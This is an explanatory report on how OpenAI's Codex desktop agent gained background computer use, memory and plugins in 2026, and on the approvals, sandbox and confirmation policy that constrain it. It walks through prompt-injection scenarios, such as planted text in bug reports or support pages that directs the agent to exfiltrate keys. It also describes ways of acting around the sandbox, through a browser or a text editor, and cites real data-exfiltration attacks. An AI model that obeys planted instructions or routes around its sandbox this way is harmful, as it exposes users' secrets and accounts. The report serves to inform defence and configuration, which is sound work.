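# Permissions and safeguards for Codex background computer use and memory, April 2026

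## What did the April 2026 update let Codex do?

Codex is OpenAI's AI agent for programming and, increasingly, other computer work. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and its language model works through the task by reading files, running commands and calling other software. OpenAI launched Codex in April 2025. On 16 April 2026, the company updated the Codex desktop app so that the agent could operate other applications on a Mac in the background, carry notes from one task to the next, return to unfinished work on a schedule, and use outside services through more than 90 new plugins. These abilities need access to things people usually keep private, such as the screen or a mailbox, and OpenAI set up separate controls for each kind of access.

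### Codex before the update

For most of its first year, Codex was a tool for programmers, who used it in a terminal, in a code editor or on the web. OpenAI added a desktop app for macOS in early 2026 and a Windows version on 4 March. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) presented it as a place to supervise several agents at once. Each task has its own thread, a continuing conversation with its own settings, and agents working on the same code each get a separate copy so that their edits don't conflict. Users could already write skills, which are packages of instructions, resources and scripts for recurring jobs. They could also set up automations, which ran instructions on a schedule and queued the results for review.

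The app came with a sandbox, a set of limits on what the agent's commands can change or reach. The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold even when the model makes a bad decision. By default, Codex could edit files only in the folder or branch where it was working, and its web search used cached pages. To run a command that needed more access, such as to the network, it had to request the user's approval. A setting called the approval policy determines when Codex must ask.

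Approval prompts interrupt users. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), an account by OpenAI staff, describes users who tire of the prompts and switch to Full Access, the mode with no sandbox and no approval prompts. This trade-off existed before Codex could operate desktop apps.

OpenAI added plugins to Codex in March 2026, according to its *Codex changelog* (2026). A plugin is an installable bundle that can hold skills, connections to outside apps, and settings for MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that uses MCP to offer an agent particular functions, such as searching a company's list of open bugs.

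### What OpenAI announced on 16 April

OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), which announced the update, lists background Computer Use first. Codex looks at the screen, and clicks and types in ordinary desktop applications with its own cursor, so the user can keep working in another window. Several agents can work on one Mac in parallel. OpenAI recommended the feature for testing apps, checking user interface changes, and working with software that has no API through which other programs can control it directly.

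Other companies' agents could already operate desktop apps. Engadget's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app* names Anthropic's Claude Cowork as one, and reports that OpenAI saw its advantage in letting the agent and user work side by side without slowing the machine. Working in the background also affects safety, because a user who is busy in one window may not be watching what the agent does in another.

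OpenAI's descriptions of which apps Codex could use differ. Andrew Ambrosino, who leads development of the app, told reporters that the feature "works with any apps on your machine", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI drastically updates Codex desktop app to use all other apps*. The April entry in OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) suggests narrower uses: native app testing, phone simulators, "low-risk app settings" and bugs that appear only in a graphical interface. OpenAI's product documentation, *Computer Use*, excludes terminal apps and Codex itself because automating them could bypass Codex's security policies. "Any apps" was therefore an overstatement, though Codex could still use most apps that an ordinary Mac user has installed.

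The update also included a preview of memory, which let Codex retain a user's preferences, corrections and information that had taken time to gather. Previously, the user would have needed to write long custom instructions for the same effect. Codex could also draw on memory, current projects and connected plugins to suggest how to start the day or where to resume a project. In the announcement's example, Codex finds Google Docs comments that await a reply, gathers related material from Slack, Notion and the user's code, and returns a prioritized list. To do this, it has to read a good deal of other people's writing, including messages not addressed to it.

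OpenAI said the update added more than 90 plugins, while Engadget reported 111. The ones OpenAI highlighted connect Codex to the issue tracker Jira, the build service CircleCI, GitLab Issues and Microsoft's office software. Smaller additions included image generation and a browser inside the app. At first the browser mainly let users open local pages, or public pages that needed no sign-in, and attach comments for Codex to act on. About a week later, OpenAI also let Codex click through local pages in the browser.

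### Automations that resume by themselves

The update let automations return to an existing thread with all the context built up there. Codex could also schedule its own future work and resume a long task, in OpenAI's words, "potentially across days or weeks". OpenAI calls the feature thread automations in its changelog, while VentureBeat calls it "Heartbeat Automations". Teams were using automations to merge finished code changes and to keep up with conversations in Slack, Gmail and Notion.

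OpenAI's beginner's guide *Codex automations* says that local automations work best when the laptop is awake and Codex is running. A task that lasts "weeks" on a personal Mac is thus a series of short runs, each of which needs the machine to be on.

These runs can take place when nobody is there to answer a prompt, so their settings matter more than usual. *Automations*, a page in OpenAI's product documentation, warns that background automations with full access bring elevated risk. According to the Codex changelog, OpenAI shipped a fix in June 2026 so that scheduled automations would use the approval mode the user had selected. The one-line entry does not give the number of users affected or the mode the automations had used instead. It implies that for some period after April, a user could choose a cautious setting and have a scheduled task run under a different one.

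### Four kinds of access

Suppose a developer of a Mac invoicing app gives Codex a task to run every weekday morning: read the new bug reports in the team's Slack channel, reproduce the first one in the app, fix it the way the team usually does, and run the tests. This task requires four kinds of access, and different controls govern each.

| Kind of access | Step in the example | Main control |
|---|---|---|
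| Connected services | Reading the Slack channel | The plugin and its connection to the user's account |
| Desktop apps | Clicking through the invoicing app until the bug appears | macOS permissions, then the user's approval of that app |
| Memory | Recalling how the team usually writes its fixes | The settings for Memories |
| Commands and files | Editing the code and running the tests | The sandbox and the approval policy |

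A decision in one row does not settle the others. According to OpenAI's documentation, the macOS permissions are separate from the approvals for individual apps, and file edits and shell commands still follow the thread's own sandbox and approval settings. If the developer allows Codex to use the invoicing app, that does not give Codex any new permission to run commands on the network. Someone who wants to know what Codex can do on a given machine has to check several places, because no single setting covers everything. Even Full Access affects only the sandbox and the approval prompts.

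The same task shows how an outsider could interfere. Some of the bug reports in the Slack channel come from customers, and one might include an instruction to send the app's configuration file to a certain web address before trying to reproduce the fault. A human developer would find that odd, but a language model receives the developer's request and the customer's report as much the same kind of text, and may act on both. This is prompt injection, where an AI agent mistakes text planted in a page, email or file for instructions. OpenAI's *Computer Use* documentation warns that web pages can contain malicious or misleading content and that a website may treat the agent's clicks as the user's own.

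Codex was already at risk of prompt injection before April, since a code repository can contain hostile text. The update increased the risk because plugins and desktop apps expose Codex to more text from strangers, and a misled agent can now do more than edit code. For example, it can send a message from the user's account. With memory, a malicious instruction could also persist after the task in which Codex read it.

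### Where the safeguards appear

OpenAI's announcement, *Codex for (almost) everything*, did not mention the sandbox, permission prompts or prompt injection, although the company had given the sandbox a paragraph when it introduced the desktop app a few months earlier. Press coverage mostly followed the announcement. Help Net Security's *Codex can now operate between apps. Where are the boundaries?* described the new features but did not answer the question in its headline.

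OpenAI set out the feature's boundaries in its product documentation, where users would find them when installing it. *Computer Use* describes the system permissions and the approval required for each app. It also advises users to keep sensitive apps closed and to stay present when a task involves payments, passwords or security settings. That advice fits poorly with the announcement, which described agents that work in the background for weeks.

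The documentation exists in two versions that are identical except that one has a section on locked use, a feature from May that lets Computer Use continue after the Mac's screen locks. The version without that section is undated, but it is presumably older and therefore a better guide to what OpenAI told users in the first weeks.

### Who could use it, and when

The April update went to desktop app users who had signed in with a ChatGPT account. Computer Use was available only on macOS. Windows users had the app and its plugins, but Codex could not control the cursor on their machines.

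OpenAI's announcement said that Computer Use would reach users in the EU and the UK "soon", and that memory and suggestions would come later to those users and to Enterprise and Edu customers. The documentation and the changelog exclude a larger area from Computer Use, covering the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the UK and Switzerland. Enterprise customers outside those regions waited longer for Computer Use than the announcement implied. The changelog does not list it as new for them until June.

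OpenAI gave no reason for the regional delay in either the announcement or the changelog. European data-protection law is the natural guess, since the product takes screenshots and stores notes about its user. That would be consistent with OpenAI's later decision to leave Memories off by default when they reached these regions. But the company also held back Record & Replay, a June feature that turns a demonstrated workflow into a skill, from the same countries, so the delay may reflect a general habit of releasing in stages as much as a legal problem with the April features.

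Computer Use came to Windows at the end of May, but it cannot run in the background there. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* explains that Codex moves the pointer and takes over the foreground while a task runs. The user therefore sees the agent at work and cannot use that session until it finishes.

The main dates in 2026 are these:

- 16 April: OpenAI releases the update, with background Computer Use on macOS, the memory preview, the new plugins and automations that resume a thread.
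- About 20 April: Chronicle, a research preview that builds memories from captures of the user's screen. NewMaxx (2026), in *OpenAI’s Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context*, passed on coverage of it that day.
- About 23 April: Auto-review, which sends eligible approval requests to a second agent instead of the user. OpenAI listed it in the changelog alongside the GPT-5.5 model, and Trębacz and colleagues, writing on 30 April, dated the release to the week before.
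- 21–22 May: locked use on the Mac, which MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) covered on 22 May.
- Late May: Computer Use on Windows, the last release that OpenAI lists for that month in the Codex changelog.
- 16 June: Computer Use, Memories and Chronicle reach the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. The day comes from Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI in Europe*; the changelog gives only the month.
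- 9 July: OpenAI merges the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app, as the company announced in OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Codex keeps its own view and history there, and Computer Use becomes available to ChatGPT as well.

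## What must a user allow before Codex can control an app?

Computer Use is off by default in the Codex app. Before Codex can control an app, the user must install a plugin, grant Codex two macOS permissions, and then approve that app. macOS enforces its own permissions, which are broad, and Codex enforces the narrower approvals for individual apps. Codex may also ask before risky actions such as sending a message, but those prompts depend largely on how OpenAI trained and instructed the model.

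### The macOS permissions

The user opens the Computer Use page in Codex's settings and clicks Install. macOS then asks for two permissions. According to OpenAI's documentation, Screen Recording lets Codex see an app, and Accessibility lets it click, type and navigate.

Accessibility also lets Codex read the text, buttons and layout of a window. macOS exposes these so that screen readers and other assistive software can work with any app. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, a hands-on review from launch week, describes this as Codex's main way of seeing inside apps. Turning off Screen Recording alone might therefore not stop Codex from reading them. Bonacci (2026), in *Inside macOS window internals*, describes a similar tool with a mode that reads windows through Accessibility without Screen Recording permission.

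Both permissions apply to Codex as a whole. Apple's *Control access to screen and system audio recording on Mac* explains that users can turn screen recording on or off for each app. The switch applies to the app doing the recording, so turning it on for Codex does not limit Codex to the program the user had in mind, such as an invoicing program or a phone simulator.

Codex's own approvals set that limit. If a bug or an attack on Codex made them fail, macOS would have no app-by-app rule to stop the agent from reaching a mail program or password manager open on the same Mac. The hands-on accounts report no such failure, but they show that such apps are technically within reach. *Codex App の Computer Use は何をしているのか* (2026), an article on the Japanese programming site Qiita, reports that when Computer Use was asked to list the apps it could find, it included Mail, System Settings and the password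 manager 1Password.

### Approval for each app

During a task, Codex asks for approval before it uses an app. *Codex App Computer Use*, an outside summary of OpenAI's documentation from launch week, lists allow once, always allow and deny as the three answers. After "Always allow", Codex can use the app in later tasks without asking. The user can reverse that choice by removing the app from a list in the Computer Use section of Codex's settings. Turning off both macOS permissions stops Codex from seeing or operating any app.

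OpenAI's page does not specify how long a one-time approval lasts, so it could cover the current request or the whole thread. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, an approval for the equivalent feature lasts for the current session. *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, a later OpenAI article, states that an ordinary website approval lasts for either one turn (Codex's work on a single user message) or one thread, but it gives no duration for desktop app approvals.

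An app approval also covers everything in the app. A user who approves Mail so that Codex can find one message has, as far as this control goes, also approved sending and deleting messages. The approval includes the clipboard too, since OpenAI counts clipboard contents among the things Codex can interact with in the target app. Claude Code's approval prompt, by contrast, lists clipboard access separately when Claude requests it. "Always allow" extends the approval to future tasks, presumably including scheduled ones. Approving a browser gives Codex particularly broad access, because the user may be signed in to many accounts there.

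### Prompts before risky actions

For actions inside an approved app, OpenAI's page says only that Codex "may also ask for permission before taking sensitive or disruptive actions". It does not define those actions or say that Codex will always ask. It also does not explain whether a fixed software check or the model's judgment triggers the prompt.

The plugin's own files are more specific. The Qiita article reproduces a confirmation policy from a skill inside the plugin, which sorts actions into four groups:

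- **The user must take over.** This covers the final step of changing a password, and getting past a browser's security warning or a paywall.
- **Codex must ask immediately before acting, even if the user has already agreed.** Examples are deleting data, sending messages, making financial transactions, installing software, creating access keys and changing the Mac's security settings.
- **Agreement in the first prompt is enough.** Codex can log in to a site, upload files or rename them. It can also send sensitive data if the user named both the data and the destination.
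- **No confirmation is necessary.** Codex can accept cookies, download files, and agree to terms of service while creating an account. This group also includes any action that the policy does not list.

Under this policy, a vague request such as "reply to all emails" does not count as advance approval of each reply. Text from a web page or document never counts as the user's permission. The policy covers only actions taken through a graphical interface, such as deleting a file by clicking in Finder. If Codex deletes the same file with a shell command, the thread's sandbox and approval policy apply instead.

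The reproduced policy comes from version 1.0.780 of the plugin, in May. MacStories found version 1.0.750 at launch, so the policy's wording in April may have been different. Its categories were probably similar, because OpenAI gives developers nearly the same list in its guide to building computer-use agents.

It is harder to establish how reliably Codex follows the policy. The policy is text that the model reads, and it governs generic tools such as "click" and "type text". These tools are compiled programs, so an outsider cannot rule out further checks inside them. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model that Codex used at launch, describes confirmation as trained behavior. OpenAI trained the model to follow whatever confirmation policy its instructions contain, so the company can change the rules without retraining. At the time, OpenAI did not let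 end users customize the policy.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 both scored 1.00 on confirming financial transactions, 1.00 on high-stakes communication and 0.94 on confirmations in general. The card does not give the number of test cases or define an error. If the scores are the share of cases handled correctly, each model got about 6% of the general cases wrong.

One user's experience seems inconsistent with the written policy. In *Three Ways Codex Can Use a Computer* (2026), a developer who posts as jxnlco describes asking Codex to wait for an Amazon support agent and try to get a refund for a stolen package. The developer returned from a shower to find the refund done. The May policy required Codex to ask immediately before sending even a low-stakes message, regardless of any earlier approval, but the developer mentions no such prompt. The policy might have changed by June, or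 the model might have treated the original request as sufficient. Either way, users could not safely assume that Codex would ask before sending messages on their behalf.

### What OpenAI bars

Some actions are off limits whatever the user approves. Codex cannot use Computer Use to:

- operate terminal apps;
- operate Codex itself;
- authenticate as an administrator;
- approve the Mac's security and privacy permission prompts.

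All four restrictions appear in *Codex App Computer Use*, so they date from launch week. OpenAI imposes the first two to protect Codex's security policies. A command that Codex typed into a terminal window would run outside the sandbox with the user's ordinary rights. If Codex could click in its own window, it could approve its own requests.

OpenAI gives no reason for the other two restrictions. They prevent Codex from widening its access through the operating system, for example by clicking "Allow" on a macOS prompt to let a program record the screen.

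The listed limits leave some cases unclear. OpenAI does not define "terminal app", so the limit on terminal apps may or may not cover the many code editors that contain a terminal panel. OpenAI also does not explain whether macOS, the plugin or the model enforces each limit. The plugin's policy requires confirmation for changes to VPN and operating-system security settings. Codex may therefore be able to change some security settings once the user agrees, as long as the change does not require an administrator password or trigger a system permission prompt.

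### How Codex works in the background

Computer Use grew out of Sky, an AI assistant for the Mac whose maker OpenAI bought in October 2025. According to the Qiita article, Codex uses nine basic tools. One lists the apps on the Mac, another reads an app's current state, and the rest perform actions such as clicking, scrolling, dragging and typing. Codex reads the state, chooses and performs an action, then reads the result, and repeats this until it judges the task complete.

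Accounts differ on what Codex reads. *Codex App Computer Use* describes screenshots, while MacStories describes the accessibility tree, a structured text description of everything in a window, with screenshots as a fallback. The Qiita writer examined the data behind a click in Apple's Stocks app and found both an image and text that appeared to come from the accessibility tree. The click was directed at a numbered element in that text. Selecting an element this way is more precise than guessing a button's position from a picture, and it probably helps Codex work quickly.

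It also means that covering a window with another may not hide its contents from Codex. MacStories reports that Codex can read the full contents of a window through the accessibility tree. In Bonacci's similar tool, the tree stays readable while other windows cover the app.

OpenAI has not published how Codex clicks in a background window without moving the user's pointer. Bonacci worked out one method after seeing the Codex announcement. An ordinary simulated click enters the same stream of events as clicks from a physical mouse, so macOS moves the pointer to match. Bonacci's software instead sends the click directly to the target program and makes that program ready for input without bringing its window forward. The method fails with some games and 3D programs unless they are brought to the front first. Codex may work differently, but Bonacci's method shows that an agent can operate a Mac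 app without moving the user's pointer or changing the active window.

The user can still see some signs of activity. MacStories saw Codex's cursor wiggle while the model was thinking, and the thread shows some of the model's reasoning about the app. macOS also displays a purple dot in Control Center when software records the screen or system audio, according to Proofpoint's *Screen Recording Policy*, a guide to the security company's monitoring software, but the dot doesn't show what the agent read or clicked.

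The cursor is little help if another window covers the one Codex is using. Changes Codex makes through a desktop app may not appear in its review pane until the app saves them to disk and the project tracks the file. A change to an online account might never appear there. *Codex App Computer Use* warns that, at launch, a scheduled Computer Use task failed silently if the Mac locked.

### One task from start to finish

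Suppose the developer of the invoicing app sets up Computer Use for the first time. The developer asks Codex to reproduce a missing "overdue" label, fix it, check the fix, delete the test invoice, and tell a colleague through Apple's Messages app. With the confirmation policy from May, the task would go roughly like this:

| Step | What the developer agrees to | What triggers the request |
|---|---|---|
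| Install the plugin | Adding Computer Use to Codex | The developer's own choice |
| Set up access | Screen Recording and Accessibility for Codex | macOS |
| Codex opens the invoicing app | Use of that app, once or always | Codex's app approval |
| Codex creates a test invoice and finds the bug | Nothing further | None |
| Codex edits the code and runs the tests | Nothing, unless a command needs extra access | The sandbox and approval policy |
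| Codex repeats the steps in the rebuilt app | Possibly the app again, if the first approval was for one time only | Codex's app approval |
| Codex deletes the test invoice by clicking | That deletion | The model, following the plugin's policy |
| Codex opens Messages | Use of Messages, once or always | Codex's app approval |
| Codex has drafted the message and is about to send it | Sending that message | The model, following the plugin's policy |

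A second run could give the developer far fewer chances to refuse than the first. The plugin and the macOS permissions are already in place, and if the developer chose "Always allow" for both apps, Codex opens them without asking. The remaining prompts, before the deletion and the message, depend on the model recognizing a risky action, so with repeated use, much of the protection comes from the model's behavior instead of fixed checks.

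The developer's original prompt included the request to delete the invoice, but the policy still requires Codex to ask for confirmation immediately before deleting it. Codex must also finish all safe preparation first, so the confirmation request may appear some time after the developer has left the task to run.

### OpenAI's advice to users

OpenAI's documentation gives users a list of precautions. Codex's software supports some of them:

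- **Review each app request, and save "Always allow" for trusted apps.** Codex supplies the prompt and the list, but it cannot judge whether the user has thought about the answer.
- **Stop the task or take over when necessary.** The user can do this at any time. OpenAI specifically advises canceling if Codex starts working in the wrong window, which helps only if the user notices.
- **Stay present for payments, passwords, and account or security settings.** The confirmation policy covers many of these actions, and the bar on administrator access covers a few more. Neither checks that anyone is at the computer.

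Users are responsible for the remaining precautions. OpenAI recommends giving Codex one clear app or task at a time, keeping sensitive apps closed unless the task requires them, and avoiding tasks that involve secrets unless the user can approve each step. It does not describe any mechanism that enforces these precautions.

OpenAI advises users to close sensitive apps, even though it also writes that Codex can see and act "only in the apps you allow". If that limit always held, an unapproved password manager could stay open without risk from Computer Use. OpenAI may want a second layer of protection, or it may be thinking of apps that the user approved for an earlier task. Either way, closing the app protects the user even if the approval check fails.

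OpenAI gives stricter advice to developers who build their own agents. Its developer guide recommends using an isolated browser or virtual machine whenever possible and blocking all websites and actions that aren't on an approved list. The Codex feature operates apps on the user's real desktop, where their files and accounts already are. This makes it useful without much setup, but it lacks the isolation that the guide recommends.

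Some users add their own rules. In *Three Ways Codex Can Use a Computer*, jxnlco stays present for payments and credentials, and uses AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions, to tell Codex to ask before sending, buying or submitting anything. Such a rule can be stricter than OpenAI's, but it still depends on the model following it.

### What changed after April

OpenAI's basic design changed little through the spring. The launch-week summary already describes the two macOS permissions, the app approvals and the four bars. A Chinese version of the documentation from early May, *让 Codex 操作电脑*, has the same safety advice as OpenAI's later English text. The main addition in May was the section on locked use.

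By late August, Codex had moved into the new ChatGPT desktop app and the setup instructions had changed. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, the user installs Computer Use from the Plugins page in ChatGPT's Work section and chooses which desktop apps it may use under Settings. The user can remove access in the "Always-allowed apps" list. On a Mac, the user must still grant the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions.

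The newer guide is shorter and written for a wider audience, with examples such as checking a budget spreadsheet or starting a playlist. It tells users to remove access they no longer need, but leaves out the four bars, the advice to close sensitive apps and the warning about secrets. Someone who learns the feature from this guide alone therefore gets less warning than a Codex user got in April, though the agent can still click and type in the apps they allow. The omissions do not show that OpenAI withdrew any of the protections.

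## What does the sandbox leave uncovered on the desktop?

The sandbox is Codex's strongest control, but it covers only the commands Codex runs and the file edits it makes directly. When Codex clicks a button in an approved desktop app, the app acts with its own permissions, which are usually much broader. An upload that the sandbox would block if Codex ran it as a command can therefore go through in a browser.

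### Sandbox modes and approval policies

The sandbox works together with the approval policy, and users can adjust both. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of product documentation, describes three common sandbox modes:

| Mode | Files | Network access for commands |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Codex can read files but needs approval to edit them or run commands | Needs approval |
| Workspace-write | Codex can read files, and can edit and run routine commands in the workspace | Off by default; Codex asks when a command needs it |
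| Danger-full-access | No sandbox limits | No sandbox limits |

The workspace is the folder where Codex is working, plus temporary folders such as /tmp. Workspace-write is the default for local work. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, however, Codex recommends read-only at launch if no version-control tool such as Git is tracking the folder. OpenAI doesn't say why, but presumably it is because Git makes an agent's changes easy to see and undo.

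The .git, .agents and .codex folders inside the workspace, and everything in them, stay read-only even in workspace-write mode. A .git folder can hold scripts that Git runs automatically, and a .codex folder can hold settings for Codex itself. If a misled agent could write to these folders, it might plant a script that later ran outside the sandbox, or loosen its own limits.

The approval policy has three common values:

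- **Untrusted:** Codex runs commands that it knows only read data, and asks before running others.
- **On-request:** Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it.
- **Never:** Codex does not ask.

Choosing "never" doesn't by itself give Codex any extra access, although it sounds like the most permissive choice. If a user combines it with read-only mode, Codex can only read files and can't ask for more access. The risky combination is "never" with danger-full-access, which OpenAI calls Full Access. Trębacz and colleagues write that the environment then enforces no rules, and they list malicious code, stolen data and attempts to find passwords among the dangers.

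In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox's limits. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user who approved requests by hand. The proportions vary with the task and the settings.

### How macOS enforces the limits

On a Mac, Codex runs each command through Seatbelt, a sandboxing framework built into macOS. Codex gives macOS a profile that matches the chosen mode, and macOS blocks any operation the profile does not allow, such as saving a file outside the workspace.

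In its account of building a sandbox for Windows, OpenAI explains that the limits also apply to the whole "process tree", meaning the command Codex runs and any programs started from it. A test runner therefore can't avoid the limits by launching a second program.

This design is older than Computer Use. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, described how the terminal version of Codex used Seatbelt to confine writing to approved folders and block outgoing network access by default. OpenAI documented the same network default in March 2026. Users can check the limits with a Codex command that runs any program under the Mac sandbox and can log what macOS blocks.

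The sandbox lets commands connect to any outside address if users turn on network access without adding restrictions. An optional network proxy limits commands to listed domains. OpenAI warns that the proxy reduces, but does not eliminate, the risk of an attack that points a permitted domain name at a private machine.

Another kind of exception lets chosen commands run outside the sandbox. OpenAI uses these exceptions internally so that engineers don't have to approve common, harmless commands. One lets Codex view pull requests, which are proposed code changes, on GitHub. The command can't change anything, but on a public project it may bring in text that a stranger wrote.

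Web search works separately from the network setting for commands. By default, Codex searches a stored index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces its exposure to hostile text on live pages. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. Search switches to live results under Full Access.

OpenAI has since made the settings more flexible. *Permissions*, an OpenAI documentation page online in July, lists three built-in "permission profiles" that correspond closely to the older modes. Users can also define their own. The forum post *Codex Permission Profiles* describes the profiles as a replacement for the old modes, with separate rules for reading, writing and denying access to particular files. The profiles were in beta at the time.

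The sandbox's purpose is still to run commands within file and network limits that the user controls, as Bolin (2026) describes in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, an OpenAI engineering article from November. Bolin presents model training as the foundation of OpenAI's approach to safety, and protections in the Codex software as an addition to it. Many of those software protections are missing when Codex clicks in a desktop app.

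### What Codex can read by default

The sandbox's standard limits mostly restrict writing and network access. *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026), a guide from the AI security company PromptArmor, criticizes the desktop app because it "can read any file on the user's computer", even in its default mode.

PromptArmor is right that the workspace boundary does not stop Codex from reading the many files on an ordinary user's Mac that have nothing to do with the current project, but "any file" is probably too strong. Codex's commands run with the user's rights at most, so they can't normally read another account's private files. macOS also protects some data, including the Mail app's stored messages, from programs that lack a further permission called Full Disk Access.

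This seems to have remained the default. In a copy of its Windows account dated August, OpenAI describes the automatic limits as limits on writing files and using the network. The newer profiles let a user deny access to files such as .env files, where programmers often keep passwords and access keys. But the user has to choose or write such a profile, so someone who keeps the default settings gets little benefit.

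Reading a file can expose its contents even when commands can't send anything out. Once Codex has read the file, the contents are part of the model's context, and if Codex can also operate a browser, it can type them into a web form.

### The same upload by command and by click

Suppose the developer of the invoicing app asks Codex to send an error log to a payment company through its support site. The app is in workspace-write mode with the on-request policy, and the developer is already signed in to the support site in Chrome. Codex could try the upload in two ways:

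| | By command | Through Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Program that sends the file | One that Codex starts inside the sandbox | Chrome, which runs outside it |
| Network access | Blocked until the developer approves it | Chrome's normal connection |
| Account | None, unless Codex supplies a password or key | The developer's existing sign-in |
| Approval | Running this command with network access | Using Chrome, perhaps granted weeks earlier |
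| Further check on the upload | None after that approval | The model's confirmation policy |

When Codex runs the command, macOS blocks the first attempt to connect. Codex then has to ask the developer for network access, and the developer can refuse before any of the log is sent.

In Chrome, Codex opens the support page, clicks the attachment button, selects the log and submits the form. Seatbelt does not restrict these actions because Codex did not start Chrome as one of its sandboxed commands. macOS treats this as an ordinary browser uploading a file that its user picked. OpenAI warns that Computer Use can affect apps and system settings outside the project workspace.

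The confirmation policy in the May version of the plugin doesn't require another prompt here, since the developer asked for the upload at the start. That is reasonable for an error log. But the support page might also contain planted text telling visitors to attach the configuration file that holds the app's payment keys. If Codex tried to send that file with a command, the sandbox would block it until somebody approved. In Chrome, the remaining protection is the model's judgment. Under the policy, text on a page never counts as the user's permission, so Codex should refuse or ask, but if the model fails to apply the policy, the upload may go through.

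Refusing network access for a command doesn't revoke the separate app approval for Chrome, so Codex could still send the file through the browser. A developer who refuses because the file shouldn't leave the Mac should say so in the conversation.

Codex has used Computer Use to upload a file when the Slack integration couldn't. The Chinese technology outlet APPSO (2026) retells the case, which comes from OpenAI engineer Jason Liu, in *洗个澡功夫，Codex 替我跟售后把退款要了回来*. Codex had read feedback from Slack, changed some code and rendered a new video. It then switched to Computer Use and clicked "Add file" in Slack. The result was useful, and Codex was not evading a safeguard, since the integration only lacked a function. But the case shows how readily Codex can click through an app's interface when another route isn't available.

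OpenAI recommends using a plugin or MCP server instead of Computer Use when the target app offers one. This is faster and has a security benefit. An integration gives Codex specific functions, and OpenAI says Codex always asks before using a function that its maker has marked as destructive. That check depends on the maker labeling the function correctly. A button in a desktop app has no such label, so the model has to work out from the screen what the button will do.

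### Other ways around the workspace

The ban on terminal apps blocks the most obvious way around the sandbox, but other Mac apps can run code or change protected files. Apple's Shortcuts and Script Editor can run scripts, and it is unclear whether the ban covers them.

A text editor raises a similar problem. The sandbox prevents Codex's commands from changing the .git and .codex folders, but it does not restrict an editor that the user opened. If Codex may operate the editor, it could in principle change the same files through it. These could include Codex's own settings file, where a user can turn off the sandbox for later sessions. OpenAI bars Codex from operating the Codex app, but its documentation does not mention using an editor this way. The model might well refuse, and other checks may exist, so this is a weakness in the published design and not a demonstrated attack.

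APPSO reports that Codex can also operate an iPhone through iPhone Mirroring, a Mac app that shows and controls the phone's screen. Liu recommends this for work that has no other interface, such as reproducing a bug in a phone app. Approving this one Mac app may give Codex access to many apps on the phone, including ones that receive sign-in codes, and the Mac's sandbox has no effect there.

For someone who wants Computer Use but not all this access, which apps they approve matters more than which sandbox mode they choose. Approving a simulator that contains only test data exposes much less than approving a code editor or a phone.

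### Signed-in browsers

OpenAI warns that when Codex works in a signed-in browser, websites may treat its actions as the user's own. For example, if Codex sends a shop a message from a customer's account, the shop can't easily tell that an agent typed it.

Liu's refund, described in the previous section under the name jxnlco, is a real example. According to APPSO, Liu told Codex to check the support chat every five minutes, switch to every minute once a representative appeared, and do its best to get the refund. No harm came of it, because Liu had asked for this outcome. But the representative was negotiating with software acting for the account holder, and would have had just as much reason to accept Codex's agreement to a worse settlement.

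By June 2026, Codex had three ways to use a website, with different degrees of access:

| Route | Access to the user's sign-ins | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|
| Browser inside the Codex app | None; it doesn't use the normal browser's cookies or profile | Testing local pages and reading public ones |
| Chrome plugin | The user's cookies, profile and open tabs | Tasks that need an account, such as Gmail or Salesforce |
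| Computer Use | Whatever the approved browser has open or signed in | Tasks that also need other desktop apps |

APPSO, following Liu, ranks them in that order, from narrowest access to widest. The browser inside Codex is the safest because a hostile page there can't use the user's existing sign-ins. The same isolation makes it almost useless for sites that require a Google login or a passkey, so users who need such a site have to give up the protection.

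Computer Use and the Chrome plugin differ less in risk than the ranking suggests. The plugin is confined to the browser, but many people use the browser for their email, company records and banking. A Computer Use task in a simple drawing program could be much safer than a task done through the Chrome plugin.

Users can reduce the risk by giving Codex a separate browser that is signed in only to the account the task needs. Codex asks for approval app by app, so the user can approve that browser and leave the main one unapproved. OpenAI also suggests a separate browser, but its stated reason is convenience, because the user can keep browsing while Codex works.

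Liu used a weaker precaution for a daily task in Chrome. He asked Codex to read direct messages and relevant news and save anything useful in a notes folder, but told it not to post or send messages. The restriction is sensible, but Codex could still post through the browser if it failed to follow that instruction or followed instructions in someone else's text. A separate read-only account would be more reliable, where the website offers one.

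### Hostile text on the screen

PromptArmor considers prompt injection the main risk for organizations that use Codex. It says that email, web pages and files can carry planted instructions, and that Codex's access to data and actions determines how much damage those instructions can do. PromptArmor recommends limiting both the inputs and the access, and advises against using Computer Use in sensitive apps.

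Two attacks on Codex show that the threat is real. In one, which PromptArmor describes, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got data out of Codex Cloud, the version that runs on OpenAI's servers. The data left through azure.com, which was on a list of common domains that users could allow. PromptArmor wrote in May that the attack still worked. In April, the company had also reported to OpenAI an injection flaw it found itself, which exposed complete emails in default mode without any action by the user.

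These attacks are better evidence than PromptArmor's ratings of individual settings, because a working attack shows that a particular protection failed, while the ratings are the judgment of a company that also offers configuration advice. By PromptArmor's account, neither attack used Computer Use, so they don't show how often planted text would succeed against an agent clicking through a desktop.

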